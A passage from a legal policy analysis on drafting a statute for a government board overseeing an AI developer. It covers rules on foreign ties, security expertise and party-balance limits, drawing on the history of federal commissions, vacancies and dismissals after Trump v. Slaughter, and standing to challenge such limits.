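| An engineer whose employer has a small investor owned by a Gulf state | Excluded | Eligible after leaving the company and selling the shares |
| A researcher who tested models for the British government in 2024 | Excluded | Eligible |
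| An executive who sold AI services to a foreign ministry and left the company last year | Excluded | Eligible, but senators should ask about it |
| A consultant whom a foreign government still pays | Excluded | Excluded until the payments end |

The executive is the hardest case, because someone who spent years winning a foreign government's business may still feel loyal to it or hope to work for it again. A drafter could add a two-year waiting period for people who personally represented a foreign government in negotiations over AI. This would affect far fewer people than the Trade Representative's rule and would not last for life. It would still restrict whom the President may nominate, and OLC might object, so Congress should put it in a separate subsection.

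For everyone else, disclosure is probably enough. Nominees could tell the Senate which foreign governments and state-owned companies they had worked for in the previous ten years and how much each had paid them. The Constitution already forbids federal officers to accept payments or positions from a foreign state without the consent of Congress. A statute can extend that ban to companies that a foreign government controls, where the constitutional rule may apply less clearly.

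### Wording for the AI board

For a seven-member board, two members with a background in national security seem sufficient. One person should be able to fill a technical seat and a security seat, because someone who has analyzed foreign AI programs for an intelligence agency may know both subjects well. The clause could read:

> (1) No appointment may leave the Board with more than five members who lack five years of professional experience in intelligence, defense, or preventing the spread of dangerous weapons or technology.
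>
> (2) A member may satisfy both this requirement and the requirement of technical experience.
>
> (3) No member may be an officer of the Armed Forces on active duty.
>
> (4) A security clearance is not a condition of appointment. A member without the necessary clearance may not take part in a matter that requires access to classified information.
>
> (5) No member may hold a position with, or accept payment from, a foreign government or a company that a foreign government controls.

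Paragraph (1) does not mention cybersecurity because it already counts toward the technical requirement. If cybersecurity counted toward both requirements, two network-security specialists could fill the security seats, and the board might have nobody who understood what a foreign government wanted from the developer or how it would likely try to get it.

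## Write a limit on members from one party

A President could meet the technical and security requirements and still fill every seat on the AI board from his own party. Congress usually guards against that by limiting how many members may come from one party. According to the Congressional Research Service, the statutes for most full-time regulatory boards require some party balance. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, courts are more likely to reject a party limit than the technical or security requirements, so a drafter should know what the limit would achieve before including it.

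### From Utah to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The oldest known party limit dates from March 1882, when Congress created a five-member commission to enforce its ban on polygamists voting or running for office in the Utah Territory. No more than three members could come from one party. In January 1883, Congress set up the Civil Service Commission to help the President replace patronage with examinations. No more than two of its three members could be "adherents of the same party", according to the text reprinted in HistoryCentral's *Civil Service Act*.

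| Body | Year of the limit | Members | Most from one party | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah Commission | 1882 | 5 | 3 | Supervised the territory's elections |
| Civil Service Commission | 1883 | 3 | 2 | Helped the President write rules for federal hiring |
| Interstate Commerce Commission | 1887 | 5 | 3 | Regulated railroads |
| Federal Trade Commission | 1914 | 5 | 3 | Enforces competition and consumer-protection law |
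| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | 1974 | 5 | 3 | Licenses and inspects nuclear plants |
| Federal Election Commission | 1976 | 6 | 3 | Administers campaign-finance law |

Congress hardly debated the earliest limits, and its reasons remain obscure, according to *Partisan Balance With Bite* (Feinstein and Hemel, 2018). The 1880s campaign against rewarding party workers with government jobs was probably one reason. The commissions' work may have been another. The Utah Commission supervised elections and the Civil Service Commission influenced who got federal jobs, so members from a single party could have helped that party directly.

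This explanation also fits the FEC, but not the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). When Congress created the FTC in 1914, and four more commissions with party limits in 1916, senators said the limits would reduce partisan bias and encourage decisions based on expertise, but they did not explain how.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is the closest precedent for an AI board because it oversees a dangerous technology. The Federal Election Commission shows the risk of having an even number of members. Most of its important decisions need four votes, so it can't act on them when its three Democrats and three Republicans disagree. An evenly split AI board could deadlock in the same way and fail to withdraw a dangerous model.

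Party limits have stayed popular in Congress. In 2015 Krotoszynski and colleagues counted about 950 bills since 1989 that would have created a new body with a required party split.

### What Presidents have accepted

Presidents have mostly obeyed party limits while objecting to them in principle. Feinstein and Hemel found no case before 2018 in which a President had tried to exceed one. The objections came in OLC's 1989 opinion and in signing statements such as George H. W. Bush's. Krotoszynski and colleagues cite OLC's opinions to argue that the executive branch never simply acquiesced in limits on appointments, although their introduction mentions its "historical acquiescence" to party limits. Both descriptions are partly right, because Presidents complied with the limits but preserved the legal argument against them.

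Compliance was also easy for a long time, because a President could pick members of the other party who agreed with him. President Eisenhower put William Kern on the Federal Trade Commission as a Democrat. A 1976 report for a Senate committee found that Kern's main Democratic credential was that his father had run for Vice President in 1908. President Nixon chose James Quello for the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Quello was a Democrat who had given $1,100 to Nixon's re-election effort. The report concluded that neither party's Presidents had appointed "bona fide, honest-to-God" members of the other party.

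Congress set a stricter rule in 2007 for the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism programs. No more than three of its five members may share a party, and before appointing a member of another party, the President must consult that party's leaders in Congress. The consultation requirement makes it harder to appoint someone who is a Democrat or Republican in name only. But under the reasoning in Justice Kennedy's 1989 concurrence, it would be even more vulnerable to constitutional challenge than a party limit, because it regulates how the President takes advice. An AI board statute can omit it, since party leaders can send the President names anyway.

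In 2025 President Trump stopped making appointments from the other party. The Washington Times (2025) reported that when a journalist asked whether he would appoint any Democrats to the independent commissions, his press secretary answered "No." The change broke with tradition but did not violate the party limits.

### A cap does not reserve seats

A cap of "not more than three" stops a Republican President from appointing a fourth Republican, but nothing requires him to choose a Democrat instead. He can fill the last two seats with independents or Libertarians.

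Presidents rarely used this freedom in the period that Feinstein and Hemel studied. Among 216 appointments between 1979 and 2014 to seats that members of the President's party could not fill, they found seven independents, most of whom had ties to the other party or support from it. Democratic Presidents chose three who had worked for Republican senators. Republican Presidents chose two, Mary Schapiro and Thomas Curry, who later received posts from Democratic Presidents. Only one of the seven choices drew a recorded complaint. In the 1980s, after President Reagan put an independent, Mary Azcuenaga, on the Federal Trade Commission, a Democratic senator wondered why Reagan never gave independents the Republican seats.

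Those Presidents seem to have followed a custom that the statutes did not require, and a later President can abandon it. Such a custom can last for decades. The National Labor Relations Board has no statutory limit on members from one party, but from the 1950s until at least 2014 Presidents filled no more than three of its five seats from their own party.

It would be a mistake for Congress to reserve seats openly for the opposition, for example by requiring that at least two of the AI board's seven members belong to the largest party opposing the President. Such a rule would exclude independents from those seats, and independents may include many of the best engineers. OLC attacked this kind of rule in 1989. The rule would also leave unclear what happens to those members when their party wins the presidency.

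### The switches at the Civil Rights Commission

A President can also appoint another member of his own party if a sitting member leaves the party. This happened at the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights, which investigates and reports on discrimination but cannot enforce the law. The President appoints four of its eight members, and congressional leaders appoint the others. No more than four may "at any one time" be of the same party. According to *The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights* (Laney 2008), Congress adopted this structure in 1983, after President Reagan had fired three commissioners who criticized his civil rights policies.

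Russell Redenbaugh, a Republican commissioner, reportedly became an independent in 2003. Abigail Thernstrom, another Republican, did the same in October 2004. On December 6, President George W. Bush appointed two new Republicans, bringing the official number to four. Counting Redenbaugh and Thernstrom, six of the eight commissioners were or had recently been Republicans, one more than the five votes needed to approve a report. Thernstrom denied that her change of registration had anything to do with the commission. She had registered as a Republican again by January 2008, after another Republican's term had ended, according to the Leadership Conference on Civil Rights' *Rescind the OLC Opinion that Undermines the Credibility of the U.S. Commission* (2008).

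On the day of the two appointments, OLC advised the White House on how to apply the party limit. The Department of Justice's *Political Balance Requirement for the Civil Rights Commission* (2004) concluded that the President should consider the sitting members' parties on the day he appoints a new member, not on the day they joined. OLC reasoned that the general limit applies to members' parties "at any one time", while a separate rule for the congressional leaders' choices applies to the party from which members are "appointed". OLC had read similar wording the same way in 1975, when it found that a trustee who had to be "appointed" from private life could later take a government job.

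The Leadership Conference and other civil rights groups asked the Attorney General to withdraw the opinion. They argued that Congress had wanted a bipartisan commission and that each member should count toward the party they belonged to when appointed. Talking Points Memo's *DoJ Wrong to Bless Admin Civil Rights Panel Stacking Scheme* reported that the Congressional Research Service had concluded a court would probably find OLC's opinion unpersuasive and the two appointments unlawful, partly because Congress had changed the law in 1983 to prevent such maneuvers.

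OLC's reading seems to fit the text better than the critics' reading does, and judges now give a statute's words more weight than what its sponsors wanted. But OLC's reading lets members make room for allies by changing their party registration. The critics' reading would let an independent join the President's party the day after taking the seat and never count toward the limit. OLC also did not decide what should happen if a sitting member switched parties and gave one party five seats. A drafter can settle these questions in a few lines.

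The opinion did not discuss how to establish which party someone belongs to, and most statutes do not define party membership. Voter registration is the obvious evidence, but about twenty states do not register voters by party, including Virginia, where many federal officials live. Campaign donations are an unreliable substitute. Feinstein and Hemel had donation records for 33 FCC appointees, eleven of whom had given to candidates of both parties.

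### Whether the limits change who serves

The examples of Kern and Quello suggest that party limits do little. Feinstein and Hemel tested this using appointees to 23 agencies under six Presidents, from 1979 to 2014. They found usable donation records for 578 of the 722 appointees. They took each person's score from a database that rates donors from −2 (most liberal) to 2 (most conservative) by the candidates and groups they support. The average donor scores 0, and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely donors are spread, is 1.

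They then compared the people whom each President chose from his own party with those he chose from the other one:

| President | Average score, own party | Average score, other party | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carter (1979–80 only) | −0.49 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Reagan | 0.80 | −0.01 | 0.80 |
| George H. W. Bush | 0.85 | −0.16 | 1.01 |
| Clinton | −0.88 | 0.75 | 1.62 |
| George W. Bush | 0.87 | −0.83 | 1.70 |
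| Obama (2009–14 only) | −1.02 | 0.90 | 1.92 |

The Democrats Reagan appointed were centrists on average, but by the 2000s, Democrats appointed by Republican Presidents looked almost the same ideologically as those appointed by Democratic Presidents. The change did not simply reflect a trend in all appointments. Obama's appointees to the 23 agencies formed a liberal group and a conservative group nearly as large, while his appointees to other senior posts, which had no party limit, clustered on the liberal side.

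Feinstein and Hemel think the main cause was a shortage of suitable people. As the parties moved apart, a Democratic President could find few liberal Republicans who knew, for example, securities law. Pressure from the Senate is another possible cause, but it fits the evidence less well. In November 2013 Senate Democrats changed the rules so that the Republican minority could no longer block nominees. If Senate pressure had been decisive, Obama's Republican appointees should then have become more liberal. Instead, they were slightly more conservative over the next year, by 0.18 points. One year is little evidence, and Feinstein and Hemel do not rule out the Senate's influence.

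Donations are an imperfect measure of opinion, since an ambitious lawyer might give money to look loyal. Feinstein and Hemel checked this at the FCC by comparing commissioners' donations before and after appointment, and found no sign that they revealed different views once in office. The Carter figures are weak evidence because they cover only 20 people. But the widening gap is hard to dismiss because it is large and continued under Presidents of both parties.

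The study covered who got the seats, not policy. It did not examine how members voted, whether they changed a colleague's mind, or whether agencies with mixed membership worked better. Feinstein and Hemel acknowledge these limits and add that members may feel loyal to the President who chose them. They also discuss an unpublished 2007 analysis by Daniel Ho, which found that party strongly predicted how FCC commissioners voted, even after accounting for the appointing President's party. However, the FCC is an unusually political agency.

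A party limit also does not keep policy steady when the presidency changes hands. Devins and Lewis (2008), in *Not-So Independent Agencies*, suspected that appointing three members soon after the 2001 inauguration, one of them a Democrat, let President Bush quickly turn the FCC toward his priorities. They calculated that new Presidents whose party had been out of power needed 13 to 14 months on average to get a party majority on a commission. A President who can dismiss members at will no longer has to wait for terms to end.

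### Is party relevant to the work?

Any rule that covers only some seats makes a person's eligibility depend on who else sits on the board. This may seem odd in a party limit, but the cap on members without technical experience works the same way. The harder task for supporters under *Myers* is to show that a mixture of parties helps the board as a group.

They argue that a dissent from an opposition member alerts legislators and judges to a decision that may need scrutiny. Feinstein and Hemel's findings make this more plausible, because a Democrat who agreed with a Republican President about everything would rarely dissent.

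Another argument for a limit comes from Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, who suggested that mixed membership could stop an agency from drifting toward an extreme. He drew on psychologists' experiments on group polarization, in which people who began with similar views tended to hold more extreme ones after talking to each other. French students who mildly approved of President de Gaulle approved of him more after a discussion, and mock jurors who leaned toward a guilty verdict became more certain of it.

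Students talking for an hour are a poor model of a commission that hears from lawyers, lobbyists and its own staff for years. Discussion also moderates people less on questions they have already argued about many times. In studies of federal appeals courts, which are better evidence, judges vote in a less partisan way when a panel includes appointees of both parties' Presidents. But those judges serve for life, while a President could fire an AI board member who was too persuasive. Sunstein and his co-author Thomas Miles also noted that requiring mixed panels might encourage judges to think of themselves as party representatives.

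The relevance argument is strongest when a board's decisions could help one party beat the other. Party is more clearly relevant to an agency that supervises elections than to one that inspects reactor pipes. A statute for the AI board should list which of the board's decisions a party could abuse, because judges may not think of them on their own.

### The remaining candidates and 140 years of practice

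A party limit leaves the President tens of millions of candidates, but opponents reply that he needs people who share his aims. The study by Feinstein and Hemel gives supporters their best evidence that party limits work, but it also gives opponents their best evidence that the limits now interfere with the President's choice, since he can no longer easily find allies in the other party. In 1979 a defender could call a party limit harmless because such allies were easier to find, but for the same reason the limit would have had too little effect to be worth enacting.

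Krotoszynski and his co-authors made the case against party limits in 2015, writing that the limits force Presidents to depend on "political enemies". But they objected to combining a party limit with protection from dismissal, and could not see how a party limit alone would seriously impede a President who could fire the members. *Slaughter* has since given Presidents that power, so the 2015 argument now tends to support a party limit on the AI board. An opponent would have to argue instead that the President's choice of nominees deserves protection for its own sake, even if he can fire every appointee the next day.

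The long history of party limits helps their supporters, but less than its length suggests. Congress set no party limits for more than ninety years, although national parties had existed since the 1790s. The earliest examples are also weak precedents for a powerful federal board. The Utah Commission governed elections in a territory, where Congress has wider powers than in the states. The Civil Service Commission's first duty was to help the President "as he may request". The first clear case of a national regulator with a party limit is the Interstate Commerce Commission of 1887, and the majority in *Slaughter* was not persuaded by practices that began in the 1880s.

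Presidents' long compliance with party limits is also ambiguous. For most of those years, they could obey a limit and still appoint people who agreed with them, so they had little reason to fight it. Supporters can fairly answer that Presidents continued to comply from the 1990s to 2014, when the limits had begun to restrict their choices. No court has settled whether such limits are constitutional. Appeals courts heard two challenges to the FEC's party limit in the 1990s and decided both without ruling on that question.

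With the law this uncertain, the case for a party limit has to rest on what it would do for this particular board.

### What party balance would do at an AI developer

Some of the board's decisions would tempt any party in power to favor itself. The board might decide which campaigns, police forces and government agencies may use the company's strongest model, and might approve the instructions that determine how the model answers questions about candidates, elections and the President. A slight bias in those answers could reach millions of people, and outsiders might struggle to prove that it was deliberate. A board member from the opposition could read the instructions, ask for tests with the party names swapped, and object in public. The party in power could also use contracts and the locations of new data centers for patronage, which is an older problem.

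Party is a poor guide for decisions about safety. Whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon is a technical question, and Democratic and Republican engineers should examine the same tests. Experts do disagree over how much risk to accept or how fast to build, but not necessarily along party lines. A board of four Republicans and three Democrats could consist entirely of people who want to release every model quickly. The scores that Feinstein and Hemel used could not detect this uniformity, because they place everyone on a single line from liberal to conservative. Drawing the technical members from different kinds of work would be a better way to get different opinions on risk.

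Ho's figures suggest that party divides technical bodies less. He counted 172 dissents and separate concurring opinions per commissioner at the FCC, but three at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The nuclear commissioners may have agreed on most matters or settled their differences before voting, and the count also depends on how many decisions each agency makes. Still, there is little sign that a party limit caused constant partisan conflict over nuclear safety.

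If the parties took opposing positions on AI, a party limit could make an AI board more partisan. Members who owed their seats partly to their party affiliation might feel bound to defend their party's position, and a 4–3 vote to withhold a model would look political even if the reasons were sound. But the public would have more reason to trust a decision that members of both parties supported.

A board that controls access to the developer's models, or the models' answers about politics, probably needs a party limit despite the legal risk. For a board that only reviews safety tests, the benefit seems too small to justify a lawsuit.

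### Wording for the AI board

The clause should count recent party membership, so that a last-minute change of registration achieves nothing:

> (1) No appointment may result in more than four members who count toward the same political party. (2) A person counts toward a party if, at any time in the five years before nomination, the person was registered with it, was its candidate for public office, or held a position in its organization. (3) A member who leaves a party after nomination continues to count toward it. A member who joins a party after nomination keeps the seat but counts toward that party in later appointments. (4) Each nominee shall give the Senate a written statement of these affiliations.

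Paragraph (3) closes the gaps in both readings of the Civil Rights Commission's statute and answers the question that OLC left open. The following table shows who could take the seventh seat on a board that already has four Republicans, assuming that courts read an ordinary cap as OLC did in 2004:

| Nominee | Ordinary cap | Draft clause |
|---|---|---|
| A registered Democrat | Eligible | Eligible |
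| A Libertarian who has never been a Republican | Eligible | Eligible |
| An engineer who left the Republican Party last month | Eligible | Ineligible |
| A Republican, after a sitting Republican re-registers as an independent | Eligible | Ineligible |
| A Virginian who has never joined a party but gives money only to Republicans | Probably eligible | Eligible |

The draft would exclude a few people who had honestly changed their minds about politics, though they could still fill a vacancy among their old party's four places. It would not exclude the Virginian. A wider definition could count donations or voting in primary elections, but it would also cover people who had once given $50 to a friend's campaign. The Senate would have to decide whether a nominee with no formal ties to the President's party was independent of it.

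## Plan for vacancies, dismissals and lawsuits

The draft party limit would stop a President from putting a fifth member of his own party on a seven-member board, but it would not make him keep the other three members. Since *Trump v. Slaughter* he can dismiss them, and he does not have to fill their seats. A President can therefore have a one-party board without breaking the limit, and several commissions have become one-party since January 2025.

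### How five members can run a nine-seat board

Suppose Congress gives the AI board nine seats and allows no more than five members from one party. It also sets a quorum of five, so the board can do business only if at least five members take part. A Republican President takes office when the board has five Democrats and four Republicans.

| Step | Republicans | Democrats | Empty seats | Can the board act? |
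|---|---|---|---|---|
| The President takes office | 4 | 5 | 0 | Yes |
| He dismisses the five Democrats | 4 | 0 | 5 | No, it is one member short |
| The Senate confirms one more Republican | 5 | 0 | 4 | Yes |

The board never has more than five Republicans, so the President has obeyed the limit throughout. Congress designed the board for nine members, but if all five current members vote, three of them can decide whether to release a model.

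A President whose party already held five seats would not need the Senate, because he could quickly dismiss the four Democrats.

The next President, if a Democrat, might have a harder time because she would inherit five Republicans and four empty seats. If she dismissed all five, the board could do nothing until the Senate had confirmed five new members, while the developer's staff kept training models and selling access to them. She might have to keep some of the Republicans for months to have a working board.

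A President who disliked the board could create that gap on purpose. Bednar and Phillips (2025) warned the Supreme Court in a *Slaughter* brief that the President's position would let him "disable or restructure commissions at will". A higher quorum would prevent five allies from acting alone, but it would also make the board easier to disable.

### The record since January 2025

The Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that works to improve the federal government, tracked what happened to 33 full-time boards and commissions after President Trump returned to office (Piper, *Dismantling Independence*). Of these, 23 have some kind of party-balance requirement.

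| What Piper counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Democrats whom Trump dismissed, or tried to dismiss, from boards with a party-balance requirement | 16, on 11 boards |
| Members with statutory protection whom he dismissed or tried to dismiss | 20, on 12 boards |
| New Republican members confirmed | 12 |
| New Democratic members confirmed | 0 |
| Boards left with no member from the opposition | 9 |

Adding the 16 and the 20 could double-count, because Piper is inconsistent about whether the two groups overlap. The count also dates from early 2026, before the Supreme Court's ruling. The Senate has confirmed large groups of nominees since then, so the number of new Republicans has probably risen.

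The nine boards make up nearly 40 percent of the boards with a party-balance requirement. They include the Federal Trade Commission, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. Trump dismissed some of the missing Democrats, and others resigned.

The Consumer Product Safety Commission, which orders recalls of dangerous products, shows how dismissals and vacancies can reduce a commission to one member. It has five seats, and no more than three members may belong to the same party. In his first term, President Trump chose as its chair a Republican whom President Obama had appointed to the commission, and President Biden later nominated a Republican to help keep it full. In May 2025, Trump dismissed its three Democrats. One of the two remaining Republicans then resigned, leaving only the acting chairman, Peter Feldman. According to Piper, Feldman holds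 the commission's full decision-making authority by delegation and has used it to issue safety standards, settle cases and change how the commission weighs the costs and benefits of its rules.

The delegation should worry anyone drafting an AI board statute, because a quorum rule gives little protection if members can hand all their powers to one colleague before their numbers fall too low. By contrast, the dismissals left the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, and the National Labor Relations Board without a quorum for several months, so neither could decide cases during that time.

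### The Postal Service nominations

The Postal Service has nine governors and the same cap as in the example above: no more than five may belong to the same party. *USPS nominations test the future of bipartisan boards* (Heckman and Wagner, 2026) reported that by July 2026 the administration had sent the Senate only Republican nominees. MoveOn counted four in *Protect our elections*, its petition against the nominations.

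Nominating only Republicans to the Postal Board is lawful as long as no more than five serve at once. Critics object that it breaks with custom on a board whose work affects elections. MoveOn linked the nominations to an executive order on voting by mail. Senator Gary Peters demanded that the Senate freeze the nominations, according to Common Dreams' *Warning of Partisan Takeover, Senate Democrat Demands Freeze on Trump Postal Board* (2026).

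The dispute was still open in November. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Nominations* (2026) listed one candidate for postal governor, Robert Steffens, among nominees for several unrelated agencies. *USPS Board Nominations Face Scrutiny as Senate Weighs Lame-Duck Confirmations* (Kroesen, 2026) reported on November 19 that the Senate was considering several postal nominees in the last weeks of its session. An AI board could face the same suspicion if it controlled how a widely used model answered questions about voting.

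### Whether an all-Republican FCC would be lawful

The dispute over the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) depends on the wording of its party limit. In the fall of 2026 the five-seat commission had two Republicans and one Democrat, Anna Gomez. Her term had expired in June, but the statute lets her stay until the end of 2027 unless a successor takes over. Trump had nominated a third Republican, Danielle Thumann Severs. *Senator Asks If All-GOP FCC Would Violate Federal Law* (Stine, 2026) reported speculation that he would dismiss Gomez once Thumann Severs was seated. That would leave three Republicans, enough for a quorum.

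On September 24 Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat, wrote to Gomez asking whether such a commission could lawfully operate. He asked for her legal assessment and did not ask the FCC to do anything (Keith 2026, *Wyden*).

In *Wyden Warns an All-Republican FCC Could Violate Federal Law* (2026), Senator Ron Wyden argues that the FCC's party cap must shrink as the commission does, so if only three commissioners are serving, no more than two may share a party. Before 1982, no more than four of the FCC's seven members could come from one party. When Congress changed the commission's size that year, it considered a fixed number again but chose a formula. The maximum is now the smallest number that makes up "a majority of the full membership of the Commission". In the same bill, Congress kept a fixed number for the Interstate Commerce Commission. Wyden's argument relies on the courts' usual presumption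 that different words have different meanings.

Republicans have a good reply in the rest of the statute. Under the text in govinfo's *Federal Communications Commission*, the FCC "shall be composed of five commissioners", which suggests that its "full membership" is five, and a majority three, however many seats are empty. The statute also provides that a vacancy does not impair the remaining commissioners' right to use all the commission's powers.

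| Stage | Members | Wyden's reading | The reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the Senate acts on Thumann Severs | 2 Republicans, 1 Democrat | Lawful (maximum of 2) | Lawful (maximum of 3) |
| If the Senate confirms her | 3 Republicans, 1 Democrat | Lawful (maximum of 3) | Lawful (maximum of 3) |
| If Trump then dismisses Gomez | 3 Republicans | Unlawful (maximum of 2) | Lawful (maximum of 3) |

The Republican reading is probably the better one. Congress wrote "full", which would be an odd word to use if it meant only the commissioners currently in office, as Wyden argues. His reading would also let the minority party shut down the FCC, because if two Democrats resigned from a commission of five, the three remaining Republicans would exceed the limit by one. Congress may have used a formula in 1982 because it was reducing the commission from seven seats to five, and a formula works for either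 size.

Wyden warned that every license renewal and equipment approval by an all-Republican FCC would be legally defective. That seems exaggerated, since most companies that get what they want from the FCC have no reason to sue. But a company that lost an important case before three Republicans could raise his argument on appeal. If Congress wants an AI board's party cap to shrink when seats are empty, the statute should tie the cap to the members "then serving" and say what happens when the board exceeds the cap.

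### The Federal Election Commission nominees

The vacancy tactic works less well at the Federal Election Commission (FEC), because its important decisions require four votes. A President with three allies on the commission would still need a vote from the other party or from an agreeable independent.

The President can still stop the FEC from acting. In 2025 Trump became the first President to dismiss an FEC commissioner from the opposing party, Ellen Weintraub, according to Executive Functions' *The Federal Election Commission After Slaughter*. She called the dismissal illegal but did not go to court. When the Supreme Court decided *Slaughter* in June 2026, the FEC had no quorum, for reasons beyond her removal.

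Trump's two nominees, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, could help restore the FEC's quorum. Former Republican commissioners warned in a letter that Democrats could block the pair "indefinitely" (Greenwood, 2026, *Former Republican FEC Officials Push Senate to Confirm Trump's Nominees*). The Senate Rules Committee held its hearing in mid-November, which Greenwood called a crucial step toward a quorum (2026, *Senate Panel Holds Long-Awaited Hearing for Trump's FEC Picks*). On December 1, the committee voted along party lines to send both nominations to the full Senate (Greenwood, 2026, *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*).

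In *Congress must ensure FEC nominees are committed to impartiality*, the watchdog group CREW asked senators to have nominees promise, before confirmation, to explain their votes and to stay out of cases in which party loyalty would affect their judgment. According to CREW, former commissioner Trey Trainor had admitted voting out of "loyalty" to block investigations of Trump. However, such promises are easy to make at a hearing, and the Senate cannot enforce them after the confirmation vote.

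### No open breach so far

No President appears to have appointed anyone in open breach of a party limit. Feinstein and Hemel found no attempt to do so before 2018. In March 2025 The Washington Times noted that Trump had not directly contested the limits, although he was removing Democrats. In a later count, Piper describes dismissals and missing nominations but no appointment above a cap. Thumann Severs would be the third Republican on a commission that allows three.

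The closest case is still President George W. Bush's two appointments to the Civil Rights Commission in 2004, but an Office of Legal Counsel opinion supported him, and he claimed to be following the party limit.

A President who can lawfully get a one-party board has little reason to challenge the party cap on constitutional grounds. That could change if Congress required a quorum larger than the number of seats one party may hold. The President would then have to appoint people from outside the party, accept a board that could not act, or openly violate the cap.

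### What the Senate can still hold back

For decades, party limits worked in large part because Senate leaders customarily paired a Republican nominee with a Democratic one and brought both to a vote together, which gave each party a reason to let the other's nominee through. The Senate confirmed roughly 90 percent of FEC members this way through 2020, according to Piper. Presidents also consulted the other party's leaders in Congress and, for FEC seats, chose from a list those leaders supplied.

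Democrats tried to revive the custom when Trump nominated Olivia Trusty, a Republican, to the FCC. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Democratic Calls for Bipartisan FCC Nominations* records that in April 2025 Senator Jacky Rosen wanted the nomination "paired with a Democratic nominee on the floor". Senator Amy Klobuchar said she did not expect to vote for Trusty without a Democratic nominee. Trusty joined the commission anyway, and the Democratic seat remained vacant.

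Democrats made the same demand over Thumann Severs. TALKERS magazine's *House Democrats Fight for Gomez Renomination* (2026) reported that 21 House Democrats asked Senate leaders to advance Thumann Severs only alongside a new term for Gomez. Three Democratic senators pressed for Gomez's renomination at the hearing on November 10. Law360's *Dems Vow More FCC Oversight, Want Their Seats Filled* reported that Democrats also promised to call the FCC's leaders to Capitol Hill for aggressive oversight the following year.

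Such demands have little force when the President's party controls the Senate. Since 2013, a simple majority has been able to confirm nominees to these boards over the minority's objections. The majority can also confirm dozens of nominees at once, as it did with a group that included the FEMA administrator. If the President refuses to nominate a Democrat, the Senate has nobody to pair with a Republican, because it cannot choose nominees itself.

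*Slaughter* weakened pairing further by making the bargain one-sided. If the Senate confirms one Republican and one Democrat to the AI board on the same day, the President can dismiss the Democrat the next morning and keep the Republican. Senators could refuse his later nominees, but they could not reverse the Republican's confirmation.

A hostile Senate majority has much more leverage, especially when the President needs its vote to reach a quorum. In the nine-seat example, he has four allies left after the dismissals and needs a fifth for the board to act. The Senate could refuse to confirm that person until he had nominated several Democrats and their terms had begun. Once he has five allies in office, such a refusal hurts him much less.

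Rules that let members stay after their terms expire also reduce the Senate's influence. Weintraub spent 18 of her 23 years at the FEC on an expired term. If the President's allies could do the same on an AI board, he could go years without asking the Senate to confirm anyone. The FCC's time limit is a better model, although it also means Gomez must eventually leave if Trump does not renominate her.

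### Who could attack the clause in court

A person who sues in federal court must have standing, meaning a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a court can remedy. This is a serious obstacle for anyone who wants a court to strike down a party limit. The limit restricts the President's choice, but the President can ignore it and wait for someone else to sue.

A group connected with the National Rifle Association (NRA) tried to challenge the FEC's limit after the agency sued over a payment. In 1988 the NRA's lobbying arm paid about $415,745 for two fundraising mailings for the NRA's political committee. The committee repaid the money in August but ran short of funds before the elections, and the lobbying arm returned the money in October. The FEC called the October payment an illegal corporate contribution, and a district court imposed a $40,000 penalty.

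The NRA defendants argued that the FEC could not sue anyone because Congress had set it up unconstitutionally. They objected to the party limit, which they said interfered with the President's power to nominate, and to the two nonvoting members who worked for Congress, the Secretary of the Senate and the Clerk of the House. The district court refused to consider the party-limit argument because it concerned the President's rights rather than the defendants' own.

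In October 1993 the federal appeals court in Washington reversed the penalty because two congressional officials sat on the commission. Silberman (1993) wrote for the court in *Federal Election Com'n v. NRA Political Victory Fund* that Congress could not place its own agents there, even without a vote. The court removed them and left the rest of the statute in force. The FEC, now with six members, then reapproved its earlier regulations and cases.

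The appeals court declined to decide whether the party limit was constitutional. According to the FEC's account of the case, the court reasoned that the Senate's confirmation process, not the statute, arguably restrained the President, because "without the statute the President could have appointed exactly the same members". The defendants therefore could not show that the limit had caused their injury.

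This reasoning protects any limit that Presidents obey without objecting, because nobody can prove whom they would have chosen otherwise. The reasoning looks weaker now that Feinstein and Hemel have found that party limits probably changed who served. A President could also provide that proof by naming a Republican he would have appointed if the AI board's Republican seats had not been full.

Later courts may be more generous to challengers. Silberman himself let the NRA defendants object to the congressional officials without showing that a lawfully composed FEC would have treated them better. The Supreme Court took a similar approach to the removal challenge in *Seila Law*. The Court has never reviewed the 1993 ruling on party limits. The FEC appealed, but the Court dismissed the case in December 1994 because the agency lacked the required authorization from the Solicitor General.

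### What the Delaware case adds

Someone excluded from office by a party rule has a different argument, based on the First Amendment right to choose one's political associations. James Adams, a Delaware lawyer and former Democrat, raised it against the state's rules for choosing judges. One rule barred any party from holding more than a bare majority of the seats on a court. A second reserved the remaining seats on the three highest courts for "the other major political party", so Adams, as an independent, could not get a seat on any of those three.

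The Supreme Court ruled against Adams in December 2020 without deciding whether either rule was constitutional. All eight participating justices agreed that he lacked standing (SCOTUSblog, *Carney v. Adams*) because he had not shown that he was "able and ready" to apply for a judgeship in the near future (Faegre Drinker, *Supreme Court Decides Carney v. Adams*, 2020). The question could return in a later case (SCOTUSblog, *Court throws out challenge to Delaware rules on bipartisanship in judiciary*, 2020).

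Fairly soon afterward, Adams applied for five judgeships and sued again, this time only over the major-party rule. In September 2022 a federal judge refused to dismiss the new case (Chase, *Judge won’t toss lawsuit over Del. court political balance*, 2022). On January 30, 2023, Governor John Carney signed an agreement that the rule violated the First and Fourteenth Amendments and that the state could not enforce it against independents and members of minor parties (Cape Gazette, *Order ends two-party monopoly of state judgeships*, 2023). The ABA Journal's *Delaware's major-party requirement for judges on top state courts won’t be enforced* reports that the bare-majority rule remained in place.

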